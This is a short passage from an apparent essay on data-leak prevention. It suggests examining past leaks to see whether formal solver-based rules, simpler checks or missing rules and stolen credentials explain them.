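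Investigators could ask of each past leak whether a solver with a correct rule would have stopped it, whether a simpler check would have done so too, and whether anyone had written a rule at all. If most leaks came from stolen credentials or missing rules, organisations would gain more from protecting credentials and writing the missing rules than from replacing pattern searches with proofs.
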